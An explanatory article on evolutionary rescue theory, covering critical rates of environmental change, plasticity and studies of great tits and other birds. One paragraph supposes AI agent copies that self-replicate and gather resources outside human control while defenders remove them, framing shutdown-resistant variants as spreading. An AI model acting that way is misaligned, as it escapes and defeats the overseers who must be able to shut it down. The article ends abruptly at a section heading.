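# Evolutionary rescue and the critical rate of environmental deterioration, from threatened species to rogue AI

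## What evolutionary rescue means and how it is modelled

Evolutionary rescue is the survival, through heritable adaptation, of a population that would otherwise have died out. The population is shrinking because conditions have worsened and the average individual now leaves fewer than one surviving offspring. Some members may carry, or may later produce, heritable traits better suited to the new conditions. Rescue depends on whether those traits can spread before the population dies out.

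The term "evolutionary rescue" comes from conservation biology, where rescue is the desired outcome. In medicine and farming, the same process is called resistance, and people try to prevent it. In *Evolutionary rescue*, Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014) argue that a warming habitat and chemotherapy pose the same problem with opposite goals. They also traced the citations of sixteen influential theory papers, eight from each literature, and found few citations between the two literatures.

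### Two kinds of rescue that look similar

A shrinking population can also avoid extinction if its members move somewhere better, or if they change their behaviour or bodies within a lifetime without any heritable change (plasticity). Bell (2017), in *Evolutionary Rescue*, reserves the term "evolutionary rescue" for recovery through natural selection on heritable differences, to exclude these other routes.

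Evolutionary rescue can be confused with demographic rescue and genetic rescue, which both involve immigrants. In demographic rescue, immigrants increase the population's numbers. Whiteley et al. (2015) define genetic rescue as a rise in the population's fitness, caused by new gene variants that immigrants bring, that is greater than the immigrants' numbers alone can explain. If 10 migrants join 40 animals and each animal still leaves 0.9 surviving offspring on average, the next generation has 45 animals instead of 36. This is demographic rescue, but the population still shrinks by a tenth every generation. If breeding with the migrants raises the average from 0.9 to 1.1, the additional offspring are due to genetic rescue.

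Evolutionary rescue requires no newcomers. *Genetic mixing for population management* points out that the population also doesn't have to be small or inbred, as is usual in genetic rescue. Even a large, healthy, diverse population can need evolutionary rescue after being sprayed with a pesticide.

In practice the categories overlap. A migrant can carry the variant that lets a population adapt to new conditions, which makes the rescue both genetic and evolutionary. University of Colorado Boulder's *Rescuing species from extinction* (2015) summarises an experiment by Hufbauer, Melbourne, Tuff and co-authors on the three types of rescue. After a rapid change of environment, a few genetically distinct migrants reduced the chance of extinction and sharply increased both fitness and population size. Researchers can separate the causes this way in a laboratory, but in the wild they must show that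 the trait change was heritable and that the population would have died out without it, and neither is easy.

### Standing variation and new mutation

Selection can only act on differences that parents pass to offspring. Geneticists call the heritable part of a trait's variation its genetic variance. If individuals are all the same, or differ only through luck and upbringing, no amount of selective death will change the next generation.

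The useful differences can come from standing variation, which is the heritable variation the population already had when conditions changed, or from new mutations that arise during the decline. Bell's rule of thumb for which matters more is to compare the number of copies of the resistant variant present beforehand with the number that mutation is likely to supply later. A population rescued by new mutations also tends to fall closer to extinction before it recovers, because time passes before the first successful mutation appears.

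A rescuing mutation becomes less likely to appear as a population declines, because fewer births mean fewer new mutations. If each member of a population of 1,000 leaves 0.8 offspring on average, only about 4,000 more individuals will be born before the population dies out, and the rescuing mutation has to arise in one of them. Beneficial mutations are also more likely to be lost by chance in a declining population than in a stable one.

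How bad this is depends greatly on the organism. Alexander and colleagues put the mutation rate of plants and animals at roughly 10⁻⁸ per base pair (one letter of DNA) per generation. At that rate, a population of 10,000 animals with two copies of each gene will produce a mutation at one particular letter about once every 5,000 generations. For HIV the rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per replication, and the virus population inside a patient is so large that any given single-letter mutation should arise many times a day. A rare bird species therefore has to rely on helpful mutations it already carries, while a virus like HIV can wait for new ones.

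Large insect populations are an intermediate case. *Evolutionary rescue in resistance to pesticides* notes that resistance is usually absent before the first spraying and treats the first step towards resistance as a single new mutation of large effect.

### Evolving quickly while dying out

Absolute fitness is the average number of surviving offspring per individual, and the population shrinks when it is below 1. Relative fitness is how well one type reproduces compared with the others. It drives evolution but does not indicate whether the population grows.

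Suppose a population has 10,000 individuals, 99% of an ordinary type and 1% of a tougher type. In a harsh environment, the ordinary type has an absolute fitness of 0.6 and the tougher type 0.9. In a milder environment, the figures are 0.8 and 1.2. The tougher type's fitness is 1.5 times the ordinary type's in both environments, so selection is equally strong.

| Generation | Share of the tougher type, both environments | Total population, harsh | Total population, milder |
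|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 7% | 829 | 3,493 |
| 10 | 37% | 95 | 1,682 |
| 15 | 82% | 25 | 1,889 |
| 20 | 97% | 13 | 3,948 |
| 26 | 99.7% | 6 | 11,477 |

Both populations go from almost entirely ordinary to almost entirely tough in 26 generations, which is very fast evolution. A geneticist who sampled only the proportions of the two types could not tell the populations apart. Yet one has more than recovered, while the other is still going to die out. Its average fitness has risen by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, but it cannot rise any further, and a population needs a fitness of at least 1 to stop shrinking. By generation 44, its expected number of survivors is below one.

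This is what Bell means when he writes that selection acts "with full force" in a declining population and may still fail to save it. Evolution delays extinction in the harsh population, but rescue requires at least one type whose absolute fitness is above 1 under the new conditions, and that type must become numerous enough that chance is unlikely to wipe it out. Alexander and colleagues include the same fitness condition in their definition of a resistant type, which must grow where its ancestor declines, not merely outperform it.

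Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, revisit an old result of the geneticist Sewall Wright, using a type A that thrives when rare and does worse as it becomes common. To illustrate their model with numbers, suppose A's fitness is 1.2 minus 0.3 times its share of the population, and type B's fitness is always 0.96. When A makes up 40% of the population, its fitness is 1.08 and the average is 1.008, so the population grows slightly. A is still fitter than B, so it keeps spreading. At 80%, both types have a fitness of 0.96, so A stops spreading and the population shrinks, even though its environment hasn't changed. Svensson and Connallon conclude that such effects sometimes help a population track a changing environment, but in most scenarios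 reduce the rate of change it can tolerate.

### The three ingredients of a rescue model

Alexander and colleagues list what a model must contain before it counts as a model of evolutionary rescue.

1. A severe change in the environment, coming from outside the population.
2. The dynamics of both genes and numbers over time, with each affecting the other.
3. A risk of extinction.

The second ingredient of a rescue model is that the mix of types determines how fast the population shrinks, and the size of the population determines how much new variation it can produce. Older theory tended to leave out this interaction. Classical population genetics follows the proportions of different types and often takes the population's size as given, while classical ecology follows the size and often treats individuals as interchangeable.

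Modellers then choose how to represent heredity. If one or a few genes matter, as with much drug resistance, they track a handful of types, as in the table above. If many genes each contribute a little, as with body size or breeding date, they track a trait's average and spread. Fitness is highest at one value of the trait, the optimum, and falls on either side. When the environment changes, the optimum shifts and the population's average falls behind. The distance between them is the lag, and the resulting loss of fitness is the lag load. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, point out that more genetic variance lets the average catch up faster but also scatters more individuals away from the optimum, which reduces fitness even when the average is exactly at the optimum.

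The extinction part of a rescue model matters because averages are misleading in small populations. *Predicting the contribution of single trait evolution to rescuing a plant population* models a plant that cannot fertilise itself, after early snowmelt has cut its mean fitness to 0.88. Without evolution, a population of 200 plants falls below 2 by the 38th generation. With evolution in one leaf trait, the expected number falls to 20 and then rises above its starting level. But when the model included random births and deaths, 4 of 10 simulated populations still died out, because an unlucky run of seasons can wipe out a population that small even when the average recovers.

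### Sudden, endless and bounded change

The environment can worsen in at least three ways, and results for one do not automatically carry over to another.

A sudden change, such as a pesticide, a drug at full dose or a new predator, moves the optimum once, after which it stays put. The population survives only if it reaches positive growth in time. Diniz-Filho and Bini (2019) give a simple example in which a change leaves 1,000 individuals with a mean fitness of 0.8. If fitness stays there, the population dies out in about 30 generations. If the trait involved can evolve, with about a third of its variation heritable, fitness rises and the population recovers. In a successful rescue, population size follows a U-shaped curve, falling as the old type dies off and rising as the new type takes over. The chance of rescue depends on the population's size, how fast it declines and how often rescuing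 mutations occur.

Under steady, endless change, the optimum moves at a constant rate, as in a stylised version of a warming climate. The population never reaches the optimum, but at best follows it at a fixed distance, evolving as fast as conditions deteriorate. Genetic variance limits how fast the population can evolve, so there is a critical rate of change beyond which the lag reduces fitness too much for the population to sustain itself. Bell doubts that a population could keep following indefinitely, because conditions may eventually pass beyond anything the organism could tolerate in any form, however slowly they change.

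The environment can also change gradually and then stop, as when a drug dose climbs to a maximum or a climate warms and then stabilises. In this case, a population can survive a rate of change that would drive it extinct if it continued. For example, if the optimum moves twice as fast as the population can follow but stops after five generations, the remaining population faces a sudden-change problem, starting from its accumulated lag and current numbers. The outcome depends on both the speed and the total distance of the change, so a critical rate alone cannot determine it.

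### Where the theory came from

The ideas behind evolutionary rescue are much older than the term. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, wrote of the "deterioration of the environment". Svensson and Connallon explain that he meant a population is at best adapted to past conditions. J.B.S. Haldane showed in 1937 that recurrent harmful mutation causes a steady loss of fitness, which he thought a species must bear to be able to evolve further. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, in *Tempo and Mode in Evolution* (1944), treated extinction as the likely result when an environment changes faster than a lineage can.

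In 1957, Haldane returned to the subject and calculated how many extra deaths it takes for a better variant to replace a worse one. *Substitution load revisited* sets out his argument that carriers of the worse variant must die, or fail to reproduce, at a higher rate. If the better variant starts at one in ten thousand in a population of constant size, the extra deaths add up to about nine times the population. These deaths can be spread over many generations, but a population already in decline may not have many generations left.

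Growing awareness of climate change prompted the formal models. Pease and colleagues in 1989 and Lynch and Lande in 1993 developed versions of the moving-optimum model, and Bürger and Lynch added the role of chance in finite populations. Their paper appeared in the February 1995 issue of *Evolution*, alongside Gomulkiewicz and Holt's *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (1995), which modelled sudden change instead. Chevin and Bridle credit Gomulkiewicz and Holt's paper with coining the term "evolutionary rescue". According to *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue*, Gomulkiewicz and Holt found rescue most likely in populations that are large, genetically diverse and not too badly adapted when the change hits. They modelled extinction only roughly, by setting a critical population size and treating any population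 below it as in danger. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, later derived the total probability of rescue from new mutations or standing variation when a single gene is involved.

Evidence has since accumulated unevenly. Alexander and colleagues consider the role of evolution beyond dispute in medicine but unclear in conservation. *Conservation through the lens of (mal)adaptation* calls conservation examples rare and finds the best-documented cases in laboratory experiments and in rats and rabbits that adapted to the agents people used to control them.

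That is also the reason to apply the theory to AI. Suppose that copies of an AI agent run, acquire resources and copy themselves outside any human's control, and that defenders find and remove them. The defenders are then a worsening environment for the copies. Absolute fitness is the average number of new copies that each copy establishes before someone shuts it down. Even if defenders push the population's average below 1, a variant whose own average stays above 1 can keep spreading. The analogy may not hold, since software need not vary or inherit traits the way organisms do. The biological cases come first because the evidence comes from them. Researchers have watched birds, yeast and bacteria adapt or die out under conditions they could measure.

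## Animals in a warming climate: the critical rate of steady change

As springs get warmer, the insects that many birds feed to their chicks appear earlier, so the best date for laying eggs moves earlier too. Laying date is partly heritable, so a bird population can evolve to follow the optimum. The moving-optimum models of Lynch and Lande and of Bürger and Lynch give a formula for the critical rate of such a shift, k_c.

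The model follows one trait that many genes influence, and it uses four quantities:

- k is the distance that the optimum moves each generation.
- G is the genetic variance of the trait.
- V is the width of the fitness function. If V is large, fitness falls off slowly on either side of the optimum, so selection is weak.
- r_max is the growth rate per generation of an uncrowded population whose average trait is exactly at the optimum.

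Biologists usually measure the trait in phenotypic standard deviations. One standard deviation is the typical distance between an individual and the population's average. If the standard deviation of laying dates is six days, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is about 14 hours.

### Deriving the critical rate

The lag between the population's average trait and the optimum reduces growth:

growth rate = r_max − lag² / (2V)

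A growth rate of 0 means that each individual leaves one surviving offspring on average, and a growth rate of 0.5 means about 1.65. The term subtracted from r_max, called the lag load, depends on the square of the lag, so a small lag reduces the growth rate only slightly, and each further increase of the same size reduces it by more than the last.

The lag also determines how strongly selection acts. The selection gradient measures how steeply growth would rise if the average trait moved towards the optimum. In this model, it equals lag / V. The average then moves each generation by the genetic variance times the selection gradient:

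change in the average trait = G × lag / V

When the optimum first starts moving, the lag is close to zero, so selection is weak and the average hardly moves. The lag therefore grows. As it grows, selection gets stronger and the average moves faster, until it moves exactly as fast as the optimum. At that point G × lag / V equals k, so the lag settles at

lag = kV / G

Putting this lag into the growth equation gives a growth rate of r_max − k²V / (2G²). The critical rate is the value of k that makes this zero:

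k_c = G × √(2 × r_max / V)

For example, if a trait's genetic variance is 0.3, V is 25 and r_max is 0.5, the critical rate is 0.3 × √(1/25) = 0.06 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, the lag is 0.06 × 25 / 0.3 = 5 standard deviations.

| Rate of change (k) | Settled lag | Loss of growth | Surviving offspring per individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 1.45 |
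| 0.06 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.09 | 7.5 | 1.125 | 0.54 |
| 0.12 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.22 |

At half the critical rate of warming, a population loses only a quarter as much growth as it does at the critical rate. It can therefore seem to cope well with one rate of warming but die out at twice that rate.

Even a lag that the population can sustain makes it more vulnerable to other problems. Suppose a new disease lowers the growth rate by 0.4. In a stable environment, the population in the example still grows, at a rate of 0.1. If the optimum is moving at 0.03, the lag has already lowered the growth rate by 0.125, so the same disease makes the population shrink. *Predicting patterns of long-term adaptation and extinction with population genetics* (2016) points out that when extinctions seem purely catastrophic, a gradually accumulated lag load may have determined which populations could survive the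 catastrophe.

In the formula, doubling the genetic variance doubles the critical rate, while doubling r_max raises it by only about 41%. Generation time also matters, because the climate warms per year but populations evolve per generation. Murray, Wright and Araya-Ajoy (2023), in *Evolutionary rescue from climate change*, convert the formula into degrees of warming per year for birds' laying dates. They divide r_max by the generation time, halve the result because only females lay eggs, and divide by how far the best laying date moves per degree. Their collected estimates include a common gull population with an r_max of 0.12 and a generation time of 3.4 years, and a song sparrow population with an r_max of 0.77 (a figure borrowed from another sparrow species) and a generation time of one year. The sparrows also have nearly three times the genetic variance. If selection were equally strong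 in both species and their best laying dates equally sensitive to temperature, then by the formula the sparrows could withstand warming about 13 times as fast as the gulls could.

### How extinction happens under steady change

A population can shrink for a while and then recover after a sudden change, but not under endless steady change. Once a population has fallen too far behind the optimum, it has to evolve faster than the optimum moves to catch up, while its numbers are falling.

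The decline can take a long time to begin. Suppose the optimum in the example moves at 0.12, twice the critical rate. The average trait closes only 1.2% of the lag each generation, but the lag still builds slowly and doesn't reach 5 until about the 57th generation. Until then, each individual leaves more than one surviving offspring on average. The average trait has also moved almost two standard deviations in the right direction by that point, so an observer could easily conclude that the population was adapting successfully. The population would survive if the optimum stopped moving before the lag reached 5, but otherwise it would start to shrink and would not recover.

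A population can go extinct this way while it still has genetic variance. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) also distinguishes this kind of extinction from Haldane's cost of selection, the extra deaths needed to replace a worse variant with a better one. The population dies out because every individual has low fitness, including the best adapted. In the example, once the lag has reached 10, an individual three standard deviations ahead of the average leaves only about 0.6 surviving offspring, and fewer than one individual in 700 is that far ahead. Selection still favours such individuals, but their descendants also decline in number.

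### Weak and strong selection

Weak selection usually makes steady environmental change harder to survive, even though individuals lose less fitness for being a given distance from the optimum. To keep up, the population's average trait must move at speed k, which requires a certain selection gradient. On a wide, flat fitness function, the gradient is that strong only far from the optimum, where the population has lost more growth than it would have under stronger selection.

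Very strong selection also reduces population growth because individuals vary around the optimum, even when their average is exactly at it. This loss of growth is called the standing load. If the trait's total variance is 1, the standing load is half the natural logarithm of V / (V − 1). The table below uses a constant genetic variance of 0.3 and a growth rate of 0.52 for an individual exactly at the optimum.

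| V | Growth rate with the average at the optimum | Critical rate | Lag at the critical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 2.5 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 10.1 |

The critical rate is highest when selection is fairly strong. At a V of 1.5, the population would shrink even in a constant environment.

This comparison holds genetic variance constant, but in real populations it may differ with the strength of selection. Kopp and Matuszewski note that weak selection removes fewer variants, so populations under it tend to keep more genetic variance. The extra variance can offset the greater lag, and in some versions of the model it reverses the result, so that wider fitness functions let populations survive faster environmental change.

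### Chance and shrinking variance

The formula assumes that the optimum moves smoothly, the population is large and its genetic variance stays constant. When these assumptions fail, the critical rate is usually lower.

A bad year reduces growth more than an equally good year raises it, because the lag load depends on the square of the lag. If the lag in the worked example stays at 5, the loss of growth is 0.5 and the population just replaces itself. If the lag alternates between 3 and 7, it still averages 5, but the loss averages 0.58 and the population shrinks by about 8% per generation. Chevin and Bridle add that a population can follow fluctuations more easily if they last for several generations, but that a long run of bad years can also wipe it out.

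Small populations have a similar problem even in a smoothly changing environment. Chance affects which individuals breed, so the average trait drifts, sometimes away from the optimum.

Genetic variance also depends on population size. In large populations, a moving optimum can increase genetic variance because rare variants become useful and spread. Kopp and Matuszewski report increases of up to fourfold in simulations with an effective size above 5,000, and little effect below about 200 to 300. (Effective size is roughly the number of individuals that contribute equally to the next generation.) The increase takes time, so it may come too late if the environment changes quickly.

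In a small population, the genetic variance can't be much more than twice the effective size times the variance that mutation adds each generation. If mutation adds a thousandth of the trait's non-heritable variance per generation, a population with an effective size of 100 can keep a genetic variance of at most a fifth of the non-heritable variance. When the population shrinks, this limit falls, so the population evolves more slowly and its lag grows further. This is why extinction tends to follow quickly once a population has passed the critical rate.

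### The rule of thumb of 0.1 standard deviations

Biologists call a change of one standard deviation per generation a haldane. Using realistic values in their model, Bürger and Lynch concluded that most populations could sustain at most about 0.1 haldanes, and possibly only 0.01. The worked example, at 0.06, falls within that range.

Some populations have sustained evolution faster than 0.1 haldanes. In one selection experiment, breeders increased the number of bristles on fruit flies by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation for 75 to 90 generations. But such experiments typically remove 80% to 95% of the animals or plants each generation and then restore the population to its original size. A wild population would have to survive those losses unaided. Kopp and Matuszewski cite a drought in which the average beak size of Darwin's finches rose by 0.66 standard deviations and 85% of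 the birds died.

Kopp and Matuszewski also calculated how much faster a population could evolve if it was allowed to shrink, as long as at least 50 individuals remained after 50 generations. This raised the tolerable rate by around 30% for large populations but made almost no difference for small ones. They conclude that 0.1 is a reasonable rule of thumb, though populations with high heritability, strong selection or large numbers may exceed it.

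The rule is harder to apply to a real population because such small changes are difficult to measure. To have even a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two populations, researchers need to measure almost 800 individuals in each. If they take two samples of 100 from the same population, the averages will typically differ by about 0.11 standard deviations through sampling error alone. Drift also moves the average even without selection, typically by about 0.025 standard deviations per generation in a population with an effective size of 1,000 and a heritability of one half.

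### Evolutionary tipping points

We have assumed so far that selection gets stronger the further the population falls behind the optimum. This guarantees that the lag will settle at some value, even if that value is too large for the population to survive. But fitness might fall steeply near the optimum and then level off. Far from the optimum, a slightly better trait would bring little advantage, so selection would be weak when the population most needed to evolve.

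Osmond and Klausmeier named this kind of threshold in *An evolutionary tipping point in a changing environment*. Chevin and Bridle explain that beyond it, maladaptation grows without bound and the population goes extinct.

A modified version of the worked example shows how this happens. G is still 0.3 and r_max is still 0.5, but the loss of growth is now 1 − e^(−lag²/50). Near the optimum, this is almost the same as before, but it can never exceed 1. The selection gradient is now (lag / 25) × e^(−lag²/50), which rises until the lag reaches 5 and then falls. Its highest value is about 0.121, so the population can never evolve faster than 0.3 × 0.121, or about 0.036 standard deviations per generation. If the optimum moves faster than that, the lag keeps growing.

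This limit is well below the earlier critical rate of 0.06, and it takes effect while the population is still growing. At a lag of 5, the population grows at a rate of about 0.11, and growth doesn't reach zero until the lag is almost 6. Slowing the environmental change at that stage may not be enough. At a lag of 10, the population evolves at only about 0.016 per generation, so it can't begin to catch up until the optimum is moving at less than half of the original limit.

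Researchers cannot easily tell whether a wild population faces such a threshold. They would have to measure the fitness of individuals far from the optimum, and a well-adapted population contains few of them.

### Comparing actual and critical lags in wild animals

Radchuk, Reed and colleagues (2019) examined whether wild animals are already too far behind the changing climate in *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient*. They screened 10,090 abstracts for long-term records of climate, animal traits and selection on those traits. Only 71 datasets, covering 17 species in 13 countries, had all three, and 95% of those datasets were about birds.

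Temperatures in these datasets rose by 0.04 °C per year on average. Breeding, migration and other seasonal events happened earlier in warmer years, by about 0.26 standard deviations per degree. Selection still favoured individuals that were earlier than average, with a mean selection gradient of about 0.16 and no trend over the years. The moving-optimum model predicts this pattern for a population that follows its optimum at a constant distance.

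To see whether that distance was dangerous, Radchuk and colleagues compared two lags for each species. Rearranging the earlier equation for selection gives the actual lag, which is the measured selection gradient times V. The critical lag is the lag at which the population can only just replace itself. If selection around the optimum was weak (large V), the actual lag was greater than the critical lag for 9 of 13 species.

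That condition matters because Radchuk and colleagues had no measurements of the fitness function's width for the species they studied, so they drew widths at random from published estimates for other species. In the worked example, a selection gradient of 0.16 and a V of 25 give an actual lag of 4 and a critical lag of 5, so the population is safe. If V is 50 instead, the actual lag doubles to 8 but the critical lag rises only to about 7.1, so the same measured selection implies extinction.

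The study's title therefore overstates its evidence. Radchuk and colleagues call the probability that most of the studied populations are at risk "low but non-negligible", though they consider it almost certain that at least one species is. They used heritability to calculate the critical lag but not the actual lag, and they did not check the results against the populations' real growth rates. On the other hand, the calculation left out several kinds of chance event, and most of the species were common, such as magpies and blue tits, so rarer species may be worse off.

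### Simulating the maximum sustainable rate

In *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) took a different approach to the missing measurements, simulating 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals each. For every population, they drew the trait's variance, heritability and mutation from ranges that earlier studies had found in nature, and chose strengths of selection that matched field measurements. Each population had 10,000 generations to settle around a fixed optimum. The optimum then moved at a constant speed, which differed between populations, until the population died out or had survived for 240,000 generations.

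Only 6,158 populations, about 5%, survived to the end, and the median time to extinction across all populations was 141 generations. Even this is probably too optimistic, because the simulation restored each population to 1,000 after every round of deaths, so a population could die out only if nearly all its members died in a single generation. When Pagel and colleagues counted a population as lost once half its members died in one generation, the median fell to 47 generations.

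The surviving populations evolved at a median rate of about 0.03 standard deviations per generation. They also had about twice as much new variation from mutation as the others, and after Pagel and colleagues corrected for this, the median was 0.019. Bürger and Lynch's formula gave a median critical rate of 0.022 for the survivors, close to the corrected figure. Pagel and colleagues suggest 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations per generation as a yardstick, well below the older rule of 0.1.

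The yardstick describes typical populations and isn't a strict limit. Before the correction for mutation, a quarter of the survivors kept up with rates above 6.6%. The simulations also followed a single trait that could change without limit, whereas a real animal's traits affect one another and have physical limits. Pagel and colleagues don't claim that any species could evolve at 2% per generation for 240,000 generations.

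They then compared their results with field records of 37 populations, all but one of them birds, followed for a median of 29 years. In 25 of these populations, events such as laying and arrival were getting earlier, at a median rate of 0.022 standard deviations per year. If a generation lasts two to four years, that is 0.044 to 0.088 per generation, above the yardstick. But populations with longer records were changing more slowly, and the trend suggested a long-term rate of about 0.01 per year. At that rate, a species with a two-year generation has to evolve by 0.02 standard deviations per generation, which is within the yardstick. A species with an 11-year generation, such as the polar bear, would have to evolve by 0.11.

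The fastest-changing population in the records was one of Eurasian scops owls, whose breeding moved earlier by about 0.11 standard deviations per year, or at least 0.22 per generation. The study lasted only seven years, and some or all of the change may have been plasticity, which the simulations left out. If so, the 2% to 4% yardstick doesn't apply to that part of the change, because it covers only the rate of genetic change.

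## Great tits and earlier springs: plasticity and heritable change

Over about half a century, great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, shifted their egg-laying roughly two weeks earlier. The rate, about 0.09 standard deviations per generation, is more than twice the upper end of the range that Pagel and colleagues proposed for sustained genetic change. But most of this shift required no genetic change, because the same female lays earlier in a warm spring than in a cool one.

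Great tits feed their nestlings mainly on winter moth caterpillars, which eat newly emerged oak leaves and are plentiful only briefly. A female has to lay her eggs before the caterpillars peak, so she relies on early spring temperature as a cue to when they will peak.

Vedder, Bouwhuis and Sheldon (2013), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity in Adaptation*, measured this response by comparing the same females in different years, using data on 4,742 breeding attempts by 1,874 females. A female laid about 5.0 days earlier for each extra degree of spring temperature. Her genes were the same every year, so this change was plasticity. The caterpillar peak moved 5.3 days earlier per degree, so the females' adjustments almost kept up with it.

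### The critical rate with plasticity

Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, added plasticity to the moving-optimum model. Suppose the temperature rises by η degrees per year. The best laying date then moves by B × η days per year, and plasticity moves the average laying date by b × η days. Evolution only has to supply the difference. Using this difference as the rate of change in the earlier formula, and converting generations to years, gives the critical rate of warming:

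η_c = G × √(2 × r_max / (V × T)) / |B − b|

- η_c is the fastest steady warming that the population can survive, in degrees per year.
- B is how far the optimum moves per degree.
- b is how far an individual's trait moves per degree through plasticity.
- |B − b| is the size of the difference between them, ignoring its sign.
- T is the generation time, meaning the average age of parents, in years.
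- G is the genetic variance and V is the width of the fitness function, as before.
- r_max is the growth rate of a perfectly adapted, uncrowded population, but now per year instead of per generation.

For example, if B is 1 and b is 0.6, plasticity covers 60% of the shift and leaves 40% to evolution. The population can then survive warming 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as fast as it could without plasticity. The table shows other values of b, with B still at 1.

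| Plasticity (b) | Shift left to evolution | Critical rate, relative to no plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

Increasing b from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the critical rate by more than increasing it from 0 to 0.8. Overshooting the optimum is as harmful as falling short by the same amount, and if b is more than twice B, the population would be better off with no plasticity. If b equals B, the formula sets no limit on the rate of warming, which is unrealistic because no animal can adjust indefinitely.

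Long-lived species evolve more slowly per year and usually have a lower r_max. Vedder and colleagues compared 13 bird species and found that r_max was almost inversely proportional to generation time. Doubling the generation time therefore roughly halves the critical rate if the other quantities stay the same.

### The English estimate

For the Wytham great tits, Vedder and colleagues estimated a genetic variance of 2.62 days², a fitness width of about 164 days², an r_max of 0.49 and a generation time of 1.81 years. The formula gives a critical rate of 0.47 °C per year. Climate projections under high emissions put spring warming in the area at 0.030 °C per year, less than a fifteenth of the critical rate. Without plasticity, the critical rate would be 0.028 °C per year, just below the projected warming.

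Vedder and colleagues repeated the calculation 100,000 times, drawing most of the inputs at random from within their margins of error. With plasticity, the critical rate fell below the projected warming in 0.1% of the runs, compared with 60% without it.

The figure of 0.47 is very uncertain because it comes from dividing by a difference of 0.32 days per degree between two slopes that each have a standard error of at least half a day per degree. If the true difference were one day per degree, the critical rate would be only 0.15. The conclusion that these birds can keep up is much more certain, because the difference would have to exceed five days per degree for the critical rate to fall to 0.030.

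This conclusion is less safe for other birds. Vedder and colleagues cite British records in which predators' seasonal timing had advanced only about half as fast as that of plants and plant-eaters. If plasticity covered only half of the shift in the optimum, the great tits could still survive warming of 0.057 °C per year. A bird with a ten-year generation time, a typical r_max for that generation time, and the same G and V as the great tits could survive only about 0.011 °C per year.

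### Two models of Dutch great tits

Gienapp and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about great tits in the Netherlands. They forecast how far the birds' laying dates would drift from the best dates under three climate scenarios, then calculated critical rates with two models.

The first was Bürger and Lynch's original model, which has no plasticity. Gienapp and colleagues used the forecast drift, which already allowed for plasticity, as the change evolution would have to match. The drift was close to the critical rate even under mild warming. The second was the plasticity formula, with mean temperature from mid-March to mid-April as the environmental variable. It also put mild warming close to the critical rate, but it implied that faster warming would make the population more likely to survive.

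According to Kopp and Matuszewski, Gienapp and colleagues explain this strange result by arguing that mean spring temperature was only a proxy for whatever determines the best laying date. The faster the simulated climate warmed, the less closely the proxy followed the true cause.

A poor proxy for the optimum can make a population look safer than it is. Suppose the optimum really moves 5 days per degree and the birds adjust by 3, so evolution has to make up the other 2. As the correlation between the proxy and the optimum weakens, a line fitted through the data usually becomes flatter. If the fitted value of B drops to 4, evolution seems to have only 1 day to make up, and the calculated critical rate doubles even though nothing about the birds or the caterpillars has changed.

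A single average temperature is an especially doubtful proxy here because caterpillars and birds respond to temperatures at different times in spring, as Science News' *So far, the great tit has coped with climate change* explains. If one part of spring warms faster than another, the birds' cue becomes a worse guide to the caterpillar peak. *Individual variation in reaction norms but no directional selection in reproductive plasticity* notes that researchers still don't know which cues birds use, and suggests that the date tree buds open may be closer to the real cue. The first model is more believable because it doesn't need a temperature slope for the optimum, though it still depends on a forecast of the drift.

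The Dutch population had not shrunk despite its mistimed breeding. Susan Milius reports in Science News that fewer fledglings meant less competition for food in winter, so a larger share of them survived. Late-laying pairs still left fewer surviving young than early pairs. Selection therefore favoured earlier laying while absolute fitness stayed high enough to maintain the population. The population can maintain its numbers this way only while there are enough fledglings for better winter survival to make up for the losses.

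### Why plasticity slows heritable change

Plasticity keeps individuals closer to the optimum, which weakens the selection that would otherwise change the population's genes. In the previous section's worked example, the critical rate is 0.06 standard deviations per generation. Suppose the optimum moves at 0.10. Without plasticity, the lag grows towards 8.3, and the population starts to shrink once the lag passes 5. If plasticity covers 60% of the movement, the lag settles at 3.3 and each individual leaves about 1.3 surviving offspring. The population survives, but genetic change shifts the trait by only 0.04 per generation.

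If the plastic response then reaches its limit, evolution has to match the full 0.10. The lag starts growing from 3.3 and passes 5 about 34 generations later, when the population begins to shrink. Plasticity has delayed this decline, but the population's genes have fallen further behind the optimum with every generation. The delay is enough to save the population only if the environment stops changing or the population gains more genetic variance.

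In 2020, Simmonds, Cole and colleagues found a similar sequence in a model of great tits and caterpillars. At first, plasticity kept the birds' breeding timed to the caterpillars. Under projected climate change, plasticity was then no longer enough, and evolution sped up but could not make up the difference. Once the birds were more than 24 days behind the caterpillars, the population quickly went extinct.

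Plasticity can itself evolve if individuals inherit different responses. Biologists describe each female's response with a reaction norm, a line relating her laying date to temperature. Evolution can move the whole line, so that females lay earlier at every temperature, or make it steeper, so that they respond more to each degree. *Phenological mismatch drives selection on elevation, but not on slope* examined both possibilities in Dutch great tits from 1973 to 2016. For part of that period, selection strongly favoured earlier laying at every temperature, but not steeper responses. The resulting evolutionary change was marginal because laying date had low heritability and only females express it.

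### Costs and limits

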